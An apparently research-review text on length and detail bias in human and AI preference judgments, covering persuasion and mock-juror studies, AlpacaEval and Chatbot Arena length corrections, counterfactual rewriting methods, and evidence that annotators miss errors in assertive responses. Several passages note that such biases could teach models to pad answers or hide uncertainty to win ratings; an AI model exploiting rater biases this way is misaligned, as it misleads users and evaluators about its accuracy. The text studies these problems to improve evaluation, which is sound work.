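Wood and colleagues ran their study in two sessions. In the first, psychology students gave their opinions on several issues, including preserving the environment. They then had two minutes to list their beliefs about each issue and another two to list relevant things they had done. The researchers counted the items each student had listed about the environment and split the 120 students who completed both sessions into three groups: 39 who had listed fewer than four, 41 who had listed four to six, and 40 who had listed more than six.

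One to two weeks later, each student read an interview with a biology graduate student who was "not very strongly in favor of preservation". He gave three arguments, which were either strong, with evidence from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, or weak, with support such as the opinion of a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company. Each argument averaged about 160 words in the long version and 71 to 83 in the short one. In a pretest, students had rated the long and short versions as about equally strong and equally easy to understand.

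The table shows the students' average opinions afterwards, adjusted for their opinions beforehand. The scale runs from 1 to 15, and higher numbers mean that students were less favorable to preservation and so had moved further towards the speaker's view.

| Items listed about the environment | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
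| 4 to 6 | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| More than 6 | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

Among students who had listed the least, the long version moved opinions about 1.5 points further than the short one (p < .05). Length made almost no difference in the other two groups, and the students who had listed the most responded to the quality of the arguments instead. These results are what one would expect if people judge by length when they know too little to judge the content.

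The statistics are weaker than that summary suggests. The theory predicts that length matters more to people who can recall little, so the key test is whether the effect of length differs between the groups. The difference was not significant (p < .17), and a test for a steady trend across the groups came only a little closer (p < .10). An effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups really differing, especially with only 8 to 14 students in each combination of group and message.

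Wood and colleagues also didn't control how much each student knew. In pretesting, students who could recall more about the environment also cared more about it (a correlation of 0.51), so interest may explain the pattern as much as knowledge does. A general difference such as intelligence or diligence is a less likely explanation, because the number of items that students listed about an unrelated topic, psychological research, didn't predict how far their opinions moved. The long version also contained more detail, though Wood and colleagues considered the information essentially the same.

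Students also rated the arguments and the speaker separately. The long version did not make the arguments seem more valid, but it made the speaker seem slightly more expert (p = .05), even to students whose opinions it did not change. An annotator choosing the better overall response, rather than judging one claim, might therefore reward a writer for sounding knowledgeable while doubting part of what the writer says.

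### Trivial details

Mock-jury experiments provide evidence that detail persuades. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) asked people to act as jurors in written cases with conflicting testimony. In a civil case about a car that hit a pedestrian, jurors found the more detailed account more credible, which changed how they divided the blame. In a robbery and murder case, more detail from a prosecution witness affected judgments of guilt. Some jurors said that a witness who gave more detail must have a better memory of the offender.

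Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes their 1989 follow-up, which used details that had no bearing on who committed the crime. A prosecution witness identified the defendant as the culprit, and a defense witness said it was someone else. The defense witness also mentioned what the culprit had dropped in the store, either as "a few store items" or as a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi. In one condition, the prosecution witness admitted she couldn't remember the items. In this condition, 47% of the jurors found the defendant guilty when the defense witness was vague, compared with 6% when the defense witness named the candy and soda.

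In the other condition, nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, and the extra detail had no significant effect. The jurors apparently used detail to compare the two witnesses' memories rather than valuing it for its own sake. It was of little use to them until they learned that one witness had forgotten what the other remembered.

Trivial detail may mislead even as a guide to memory. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who correctly identified a culprit were less accurate about peripheral details than those who made a wrong identification, perhaps because attending to such details leaves less attention for the face. Bell also reports that in four later studies, he and Jones found that minor details had no significant effect on judgments of honesty. Those results don't contradict the verdicts, since honesty and memory are different, but they suggest that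 trivial details persuade people only under particular conditions.

The flag example looks more like the condition with no effect, because the short response omits the parliamentary debate without suggesting that its writer was ignorant of it. A closer match to the 6% and 47% condition would be a response whose writer admits being unsure of the exact date, paired with one that confidently gives the day, month and year. If annotators reason as the mock jurors did, they will prefer the confident response even when it is wrong. However, annotators can look up the date, whereas the jurors couldn't check anything.

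### Concrete wording

A writer can also make a statement sound more specific without adding any facts. "People in Finland drink more coffee than anyone else" makes much the same claim as "Finland is the world leader in coffee consumption", but it is more concrete because it describes something people do. Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that readers judged trivia statements true more often when the wording was concrete.

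Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons tried to replicate this in a 2019 Registered Report, a format in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data. Hansen himself helped with the details. In two experiments, the effect was no larger than the smallest size the researchers considered of interest. In *Dispelling illusions of truth*, Henderson (2021) concludes that there is considerable reason to doubt that the effect exists, and that other truth effects from subtle changes deserve skepticism too. The same thesis confirmed the effect of repetition, so its methods could detect an effect.

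Like the weak evidence on color contrast, this failure to replicate suggests that small changes in how a statement looks or sounds have little effect on its credibility. It doesn't undermine the courtroom findings, because the mention of Milk Duds gave jurors new information about the witness's memory, while rewording a sentence about coffee adds no information.

### Why every detail is another chance to be wrong

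Suppose a response makes ten claims, each 95% likely to be true and each independent of the others. The chance that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If each claim has a 95% chance of being correct, a response with twenty claims is entirely correct only 36% of the time. The long flag response makes at least five checkable claims: the date, the centennial, the Red Ensign, the debate and the eleven points of the leaf. All five would be correct 77% of the time.

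Claims in a real response are rarely independent, since one bad source can make several of them wrong together. Suppose each of ten claims has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 95% if the errors always occur together, and 50% if no two errors ever occur in the same response. However the errors are related, adding a claim can never make it more likely that everything in the response is true.

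People often judge as though adding detail could make a statement more probable. In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% of participants chose the second description. It can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The added detail makes the description less probable, but it also makes it sound more like Linda.

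Critics have argued that many of these participants weren't making a mistake in probability. Next to "bank teller and feminist", the phrase "bank teller" can seem to mean one who isn't a feminist, and some people may have taken "probable" to mean "plausible". The fallacy also depends a good deal on how the question is put, since far fewer people make the error when asked how many of 100 women like Linda would fit each description. But annotators don't normally count possibilities. They see a date, a centennial and a parliamentary debate that fit together into a good story, much as feminism fits Linda.

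Detail can still be a good reason to believe the main claim. Suppose half of the people who answer the flag question know its history and the rest are guessing. Those who know it mention the parliamentary debate 60% of the time, and those who are guessing mention it 20% of the time. The chance that someone who mentions the debate knows the history is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75$$

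Mentioning the debate adds a claim that could be wrong, so it lowers the probability that everything in the response is true, but it also raises the probability that the date is right. The mock jurors were judging something like the second probability.

Inferring knowledge from detail works only because people who are guessing find it harder to supply details. A language model can produce them easily. If it mentions the debate 60% of the time whether or not it has the right date, the calculation gives a 50% chance that the date is right, and the detail is no evidence either way. A reader who has learned from people that detail goes with knowledge will then trust the model too much.

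### Longer explanations from AI

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

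This experiment is the closest of these to annotation, because the participants read text from a language model and judged whether it was correct. The results don't show why the longer explanations were convincing, since longer explanations usually contain more reasons and details as well as more words, and any of these could have raised confidence. The participants also rated answers one at a time, while annotators can compare two responses and notice where they disagree.

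Steyvers and colleagues also reworded the explanations to reflect how confident the model was in each answer. People's confidence then came closer to the model's, and they got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They had relied on length when they had little else to go on, but could use a more informative cue when they had one. An annotator comparing two ordinary responses often has no such cue, so a wrong answer can seem more credible because its explanation is longer.

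## When a preference for longer text is a bias

A longer response is often better, so an annotator who prefers the fuller answer may be right. Someone who asks how to treat a burn, for example, needs to know how long to cool it and when to see a doctor, and "Run it under cool water" leaves out both.

Length bias is the weight a judge gives to length once useful content is held equal, where "useful" means useful to the person who wrote the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, suppose that the gap between two scores depends on useful content, C, and length, L:

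$$r_A - r_B = a\,(C_A - C_B) + b\,(L_A - L_B)$$

A judge with no length bias (b = 0) will still choose the longer response most of the time if longer responses usually have more useful content.

A judge can be biased toward length even when length is a valid cue, meaning that longer responses tend to be better. An annotator who can't follow two medical answers and picks the longer one may do better than chance if the longer answers in the batch tend to be more complete. The annotator is still biased, because they would also pick the longer answer if the extra words were padding. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a feature such as length may predict people's preferences at first but become less predictive once developers optimize for the metric.

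A real preference for thoroughness belongs in C, which can differ from reader to reader. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like detailed, technical answers. Those experts aren't biased, but a reward model trained on their choices could wrongly predict that everyone wants the same detail.

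A length request in the prompt also belongs in C. If a user asks for a 500-word essay, a 200-word essay fails part of the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that the best level of conciseness depends on the task, and that summaries should be more concise than creative writing. By contrast, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists response length among the factors that have no causal influence on the true reward. This is reasonable for padding but wrong when the user has asked for a specific length.

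### Two sets of labels with the same total

Suppose two groups of annotators each label 1,000 pairs of responses. In every pair, one response is the other plus some extra words. The extra words add a useful fact in 600 pairs and only filler in the other 400.

| | Longer response adds a useful fact | Longer response adds filler | Total wins for the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 420 of 600 (70%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 620 of 1,000 |
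| Second set | 380 of 600 (63%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 620 of 1,000 |

The two groups' totals match, but only the second group shows a length bias. The first group is indifferent to filler and clearly favors useful facts. The second group chooses the text with filler 60% of the time and hardly cares whether the extra words are useful. If the added text is about the same length in every pair, length alone raises a text's Bradley–Terry score by ln(240/160) = 0.41 in the second group, and a useful fact adds only 0.14 more. In the first group, length adds nothing and a useful fact adds 0.85.

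Chance is unlikely to explain the 240. Annotators with no preference for length would choose the longer response between about 180 and 220 times out of 400 in 95% of such samples. The first group's count of exactly 200 doesn't rule out a small bias either, because a true rate a few points above 50% could also produce it.

The comparison with 50% also assumes that filler is harmless. If filler wastes the reader's time, an unbiased annotator should choose the longer response less than half the time, so a result of 50% could mean that a small bias toward length offset the annotator's dislike of filler.

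Real datasets don't label which of the extra words in a longer text are facts and which are filler. Each of the usual ways of measuring length bias therefore has to rely on an assumption in place of those labels.

### Raw correlation and regression

The simplest measure is how often the longer response wins. In the test data used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the chosen response was longer in 58% of pairs. Reading that figure as a bias assumes that the longer responses were no better on average. The longer response wins in 62% of pairs in both imaginary sets, so this measure can't distinguish them.

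Regression tries to separate length from other influences on the choice. Dubois and colleagues applied it to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They estimated the probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x as

$$P = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\frac{L_m - L_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

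The θ terms represent the general quality of each model, φ is the weight on length, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function flattens out, so a large difference in length has little more effect than a moderate one. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. The baseline model's own win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. The correction narrowed this range to 41.9% to 51.6%.

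This method assumes that the other terms capture every aspect of quality that is correlated with length. The formula has a term for a model's general quality but none for the content of a particular response. If a model's longest responses are also its most complete, φ will include some of the value of completeness. In the imaginary sets, a regression on length alone gives a weight of 0.49 for both groups. Only a regression that also includes the useful fact gives the correct weights, 0 and 0.41.

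In Chatbot Arena, users vote on responses from two anonymous models. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and formatting to the regression behind the rankings and found that length was the dominant style factor. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini fell in the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. But Li and colleagues note that length may be correlated with real quality in ways their analysis doesn't account for. Other leaderboards use similar adjustments, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adds one for loading time.

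Regression also needs a curve that matches how reward changes with length, and enough overlap in length between the responses being compared. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose with length among short responses, flattened among longer ones and sometimes fell slightly among the longest, so a straight line would misstate the bias at both extremes. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) explains that the AlpacaEval correction needs both long and short responses from every model, and that the benchmark doesn't check that it has them. If a model always writes more than the baseline, its estimated win rate at equal length is an extrapolation.

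### Comparing responses of equal length

Another approach is to compare only responses of about the same length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length ranges, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each response with a reference from the same range. When they tested it on GPT-4 responses written under three prompts, the AI judge's win rates were within about one percentage point of those from people.

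Length matching assumes that responses of equal length differ only in the quality of their content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*. But two 300-word responses can also differ in tone, formatting or jargon. The length ranges used for matching can also be too wide. The two flag responses, at 7 and 54 words, would both fall in the lowest range.

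Matching on length also removes some differences in content. In tests by Hu and colleagues, people preferred GPT-4's concise responses 10.8% of the time against ordinary references and 29.6% of the time against references of similar length. The shorter references probably contained less useful information too, so the 19-point gap isn't a measure of length bias. Matching is a fair way to compare how well models use a given number of words, but it doesn't measure how much weight people give to length.

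Hu and colleagues criticize the regression method because it gave the concise responses a win rate of 35.2%, far from the 10.8% that people gave them. This criticism seems mistaken, because the regression estimates the win rate at equal length and so should be compared with the matched figure of 29.6%, which is much closer. The same is true of the other two prompts they tested.

### Desirability and information mass

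Hu and colleagues also try to explain why longer responses win. They propose that the quality an annotator perceives is the sum of two parts. *Desirability* is how acceptable the response is regardless of its length, and depends on things like correctness, consistency and toxicity. *Information mass* is how much information the response contains, measured by conditional entropy, and it tends to grow with length.

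To separate the effect of length from that of information, Hu and colleagues changed GPT-4's responses and had GPT-4 judge them against the originals. Responses pasted three times were triple the length but contained no new information, and they won less than half the time. Responses padded with broad, unrelated details also lost, although their information mass was similar to that of the originals. When the prompt asked for more detail, information mass and win rate both rose, and when it asked for brevity, both fell. They concluded that length affects the win rate mainly by adding information.

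These results are good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't judging by length alone, but weaker evidence against a subtler length bias, because pasting a response three times is such an obvious fault that it could outweigh any preference for length.

Information mass is also different from useful content. The wrong date "1 July 1967" contains about as much information as the correct one, "15 February 1965". In one example from Hu and colleagues, the task was to say whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. Hu and colleagues attribute GPT-4's choice to the extra information in the long answer. If that information was no use to the person asking, the choice still shows a length bias as defined here. Hu and colleagues separate information from repetition, but an evaluator must still judge which information is useful.

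### Rewriting responses

Researchers can also create pairs with the same content instead of finding them. Wood and colleagues did this in a 1985 experiment, using long and short versions of the same arguments. In a counterfactual pair, two versions of a response differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. If that feature is length and judges prefer the longer version, its length should be the cause.

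Kim and colleagues use a language model to lengthen or shorten responses by adding or deleting filler, repeating sentences and paraphrasing, then use a classifier to check that the meaning is unchanged. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. If it switches to B once A is cut to B's length with its meaning intact, the original preference was probably due to length. Kim and colleagues call this switch a preference flip and classify a pair as biased if the preference flips in more than half of the comparisons with rewritten responses.

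This approach assumes that the rewrite changes only the length, which is hard to achieve. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length test with a sentence saying that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day, resistance training and cortisol. Someone may prefer it because they want to know how much exercise to do.

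Rewriting can also introduce changes that have nothing to do with the feature under study. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o usually corrected typos even when told to change nothing else. Their solution is to rewrite twice. For a long response y, they compare a shortened version with a version that has been shortened and then lengthened again:

$$\delta = r\big(\text{lengthen}(\text{shorten}(y))\big) - r\big(\text{shorten}(y)\big)$$

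For a short response, the order is reversed. The original is not part of the comparison, and both remaining versions have had their typos corrected. Averaging δ over many responses estimates the effect of length on the reward.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. A rewrite that started with a consonant scored −5.6, which would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When that version was rewritten to start with a vowel again, it still scored −5.6, so the vowel had no effect and the typos had caused the whole difference. Across the full set, estimates from a single rewrite became less accurate as typos increased, while those from the double rewrite stayed close to zero.

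The errors cancel if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward is additive. Both assumptions are plausible for typos and vowels. The first is doubtful for length, because a model has to add something, often a new detail, to lengthen a response and remove something to shorten it. Those changes depend on the direction, so a second rewrite doesn't cancel them. RATE is still better than a single rewrite, and it gave much smaller length effects for several reward models than a raw comparison did. But it measures the effect of length together with whatever the rewriter tends to add.

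### Hard cases

Suppose someone taking a blood thinner asks which painkiller to use for a headache, and one response adds a warning that ibuprofen can raise the risk of bleeding. Preferring that longer response is not a bias, because the warning could prevent serious harm. If both responses contain the warning and one repeats it at the end, the repetition is probably filler. A caveat that only a few readers need is harder to classify, because its value depends on how many need it and how badly.

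Two responses may give the same correct answer to a physics problem, with only one showing the steps. A student can learn from the steps and check them, while an engineer who only needs the number may not read them. The preference label alone doesn't show which kind of reader the annotator had in mind. Li and colleagues give step-by-step reasoning as an example of what could increase both length and quality. A regression with no term for such reasoning would attribute its benefits to length.

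Restating a clear question, as in "You asked when Canada adopted its maple leaf flag", tells the user nothing new. If annotators prefer a response because of that sentence, they are showing a length bias, or perhaps a taste for politeness. But if the question was ambiguous, restating it is useful because it shows the user which interpretation the response is based on.

A longer response can contain both more true claims and more false ones. Suppose one response makes five claims, all true, and another makes twelve, of which ten are true and two are false. Their useful content differs, so a preference for the longer response is not by itself evidence of length bias. If one false claim cancels out the value of k true ones, the longer response is worth 10 − 2k and the shorter one 5, so the longer one is better when k is below 2.5. The value of k may be small for film trivia, but it could be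 very large for drug doses.

In the flag example, the user wanted only the date, so choosing the long response is a mistake. The mistake may not come from length bias, though, because the annotator might have believed the 1967 date and would have chosen it in a seven-word response too. A researcher could test this by showing annotators the wrong date in a short response and seeing whether they still prefer it.

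### Why preference data can't settle the question

Suppose that in some dataset every additional useful fact takes exactly 40 words. One judge scores only facts, at 0.8 points each, and another scores only length, at 0.02 points per word. The difference in score between any two responses is the same for both judges, so they choose each response with the same probability, and a researcher couldn't tell them apart however many labels they collected. To do so, the researcher would need responses that have many facts in few words, or many words and few facts.

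Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make a similar point about real data. Complete answers usually need some elaboration, so they are rarely succinct. To test the effect of correlated features, they generated preference labels from a fixed mix of the truthfulness and instruction-following scores in a public dataset, then trained reward models on the labels alone. When the correlation between the two scores in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar test pairs fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the correlation was negative, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. An ordinary test set would therefore not have shown most of the loss in accuracy. The two scores have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset, so the problem is realistic.

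More data of the same kind may not help much. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), a study of robot tasks, standard reward models improved only slightly with more comparisons. The paper attributes this to the extra data reinforcing the models' reliance on spurious features. A method that also used people's stated reasons for their choices kept improving with more data.

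Some methods avoid the difficulty by assuming that researchers know how the features are related. The formal guarantee in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for instance, requires that the features that matter do not cause the spurious ones. Length doesn't meet this condition, because adding a useful fact makes a response longer.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call a feature spurious if it makes no difference to the expected true reward once the prompt and the other features are fixed. They acknowledge that preference data can't fully identify which features are spurious, and they treat length as partly informative because it contributes to comprehensiveness. Whether a feature counts as spurious under their definition depends on which other features are included. If completeness is left out, length may seem to affect the true reward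 only because it stands in for completeness.

A deeper problem is that the data records people's choices rather than the true reward. In the second imaginary set, annotators chose filler 60% of the time, so a reward model that scores filler higher will predict their labels better than one that gives it no weight. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend experiments that deliberately vary one feature at a time. Such an experiment could show that an extra paragraph of background makes annotators 10 percentage points more likely to choose a response. Researchers would still have to find out whether the paragraph helped the person who asked before they could tell whether the preference was a bias.

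## What annotators' labels reward

People who rate AI responses tend to favor longer and more confident ones. To check whether this preference is mistaken, researchers need a second, more careful judgment of the same responses. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group how good each response was and a separate group what errors it contained.

### Overall scores and factual errors

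The first experiment used 900 texts, most by four language models and the rest by human writers. Each was a news summary, a product description or an answer to a how-to question. Crowdworkers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, saw two texts at a time. One group rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The other group answered yes-or-no questions about ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar, claims to do things a chatbot can't do, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual errors, misrepresentation of the request, and self-contradiction.

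Hosking and colleagues then predicted the overall scores from the errors with Lasso regression, a method that gives a weight of zero to anything that adds little to the prediction. Six of the ten error types received nonzero weights. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. The other four types appeared in fewer than 1% of texts, so the researchers couldn't measure how much people minded them.

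A chatbot seems to lose more by declining to answer than by answering wrongly, but raters couldn't be unhappy about errors they hadn't noticed. They only had to say how happy they would be with each response, and nobody told them to check it. Only the group looking for errors was told to use Wikipedia or Google.

The weight for factual errors may also be too low because it depends on the crowdworkers' own marks, which were unreliable. Suppose that 20% of texts contain a factual error and that an error lowers a text's score by one point. If crowdworkers mark only 4% of texts as wrong, and half of those marks are mistaken, the marked texts will score on average 0.31 points below the others, and factual errors would seem to matter about a third as much as they do.

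Annotators seem to have spent little time on each task, judging by their pay. Raters earned £0.30 per pair of texts and error-markers £0.60, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical rater spent less than a minute and a half on each pair and a typical error-marker less than three minutes, which leaves little time to check the facts in a how-to guide. Crowdworkers also agreed with one another least about factual errors and most about refusals, which are easy to spot.

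To check that participants were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included mismatched texts, which the same model had written for a different prompt. Participants rated these below the matching text more than 97% of the time. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched texts, even though being paired with the wrong prompt doesn't make a text less accurate or consistent, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly form an overall opinion and let it influence their answers to specific questions. If so, a separate rating for accuracy partly measures how much the annotator liked the response.

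Looking for errors also influenced the overall scores. The people who had looked for errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the first group's scores did. The qualities annotators reward therefore depend partly on what they have just had to think about.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of 1,500 responses with instructions that the participants couldn't see. One told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, and another told it to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Because tone might change how many errors a model makes, the three researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves. This table gives the percentage of responses with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

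| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers' count | Researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers missed errors in every style, but they did worst with assertive responses. The researchers found errors in these about twice as often as in the cautious ones, yet the crowdworkers marked errors in them less than a third as often. This is stronger evidence of a mistake than any overall rating could be, because the crowdworkers were judging whether the facts were right, whereas an annotator giving an overall rating may reasonably favor a confident tone.

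The size of the effect is much less certain. The researchers' percentages match 14 errors in 57 assertive responses and 6 in 48 cautious ones. The crowdworkers' shortfall was about 17 percentage points larger for assertive responses, with a standard error of roughly 8 points, so the difference is probably real but could be small. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis and acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased.

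Complex language didn't hide errors in the same way. Crowdworkers marked errors about as often in complex responses as in simple ones, and their shortfall was, if anything, smaller for the complex ones. This is some evidence that technical vocabulary doesn't make annotators miss mistakes, though the numbers are again small.

A third group of participants rated how assertive and how complex each response was. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues note that causation could run either way, since good responses may sound more assertive. Two other features of the study cast doubt on whether the 0.68 measures a bias. The rating form asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and one of the three tasks was to write a compelling product description, which is meant to persuade. The cautious instruction also raised the share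 of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and a refusal is likely to score badly on both assertiveness and quality.

Comparing responses by instruction gives a better idea of cause and effect. Responses written with the assertive instruction scored only slightly higher than those written with no instruction on tone, while the cautious ones scored worst. So people seem to penalize hesitation more than they reward confidence, which could still teach a model to leave its uncertainty unstated.

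The study's appendix reports that ratings also rose with length until repetition became a problem. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in both the shortest and the longest responses. The longest contain more claims that could be wrong. As with the mismatched texts, people may have found more faults in the shortest responses because they already disliked them.

### Length in summaries and chatbot votes

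*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) reported that annotators tended to prefer longer summaries. Training on human comparisons made the models write longer summaries, and annotators preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time. A regression estimated that this figure would be about 65% at equal length, so length accounted for roughly a quarter of the model's lead over an even split. Some of that may have been deserved, because a longer summary can cover more of the original, and the paper notes that the best length depends on how much a reader values coverage over brevity.

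Chatbot Arena has much more data, from users who vote on answers to their own questions. The regression by Li and colleagues comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that ran the site. It estimates the probability that response A beats response B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\!\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

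The β terms are the general strengths of the two models, f is a count such as the number of tokens or headers, and γ is the weight that voters give to it. Dividing the difference in counts by their sum measures it relative to the total. The resulting fraction is 0.02 for responses of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.77 for the flag responses, which have 54 and 7 words.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
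|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the features are normalized to standard deviations, as is usual, a response one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time when the two models are equally strong. Lists appear to matter much less once the regression controls for length, probably because responses with lists also tend to be long.

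The weights are modest, but controlling for style changed some models' ranks considerably. With all four controls, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. The top model stayed first. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up only two places, to 14th, but controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th, presumably because its responses had little formatting. A weak preference among voters can lower a model's rank by many places if it counts against the model in nearly every vote and the model's competitors have similar scores.

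Length had a similar weight in later votes. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the regression, and the weight on length was 0.238. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose. The site, now called Arena, still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*. But in August 2025 it returned to the ordinary method for models that search the web, because style had different effects there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

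In May 2026, Arena also began to correct for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Users favored the response on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The preference for the left is an error, since the side of the screen has nothing to do with quality. The preference for the same company is harder to judge, because a model may do better when it continues a conversation in a familiar style. The preference for length is even harder to judge, which is why LMSYS had named randomized trials as a future step.

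### Differences between datasets and annotators

How often the longer response wins depends a good deal on whose choices researchers examine. In Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, the comparison covers three public datasets and 40 traits, such as verbosity, politeness and factual correctness. For each pair of responses, Findeis and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash pick the one with more of a trait, then checked how well those picks matched the annotators' choices. Their measure, called strength, is

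$$\text{strength} = 2\,(a - 0.5) \times v$$

where v is the share of pairs in which Gemini could say that one response had more of the trait, and a is how often the annotators chose that response. Since v can't be more than 1, a must be at least 0.5 plus half the strength. That gives a minimum for how often the more verbose response won:

| Annotators | Strength for "more verbose" | The more verbose response won at least |
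|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users | 0.16 | 58% |
| MultiPref experts (two sets of labels) | 0.30 and 0.32 | 65% and 66% |
| MultiPref non-experts (two sets of labels) | 0.37 and 0.37 | 68% |
| GPT-4-Turbo on MultiPref | 0.38 | 69% |

In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo judged each of about 10,000 pairs, so the last three rows compare different judges on the same responses. In the third dataset, PRISM, people discussed controversial topics with chatbots. They rewarded verbosity and confidence about as much as Arena users did, but preferred a more polite and less casual tone. These are correlations, and verbosity as judged by Gemini isn't exactly the same as word count.

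Among Arena users, factual correctness had a strength of 0.11, lower than the 0.16 for verbosity. Users may still care more about accuracy than length, because a trait's strength also depends on how often two responses differ in it. Responses nearly always differ in length, but they may differ in accuracy only some of the time. If one response was more accurate in 30% of pairs, a strength of 0.11 would mean that users chose it in 68% of those pairs, compared with 58% for the more verbose response. Gemini may also have misjudged accuracy, perhaps because it was influenced by the same cues as people.

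The experts in MultiPref favoured verbosity less than the non-experts did, but only by about three percentage points. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts, and AI judges even more so, may use simpler heuristics. The experts may instead have considered things that the 40 traits don't cover, or chosen less consistently. Inconsistent choices would weaken every correlation, which would fit the experts' weaker preferences for structured formatting and formal language. Expertise may reduce the preference for verbosity, but these figures don't suggest that it removes it.

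The difference between Arena and MultiPref is larger, at seven points or more. Findeis and colleagues caution that the same annotators may favor different traits when the prompts and responses change, so the gap may not come from the annotators. Lamparth and colleagues note that estimates of how much a reward relies on a feature depend on who does the labeling. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested directly in these data, is that Arena users asked the questions themselves and knew how much detail they wanted, while MultiPref annotators were judging answers to other people's questions and may have chosen the more detailed one to be safe.

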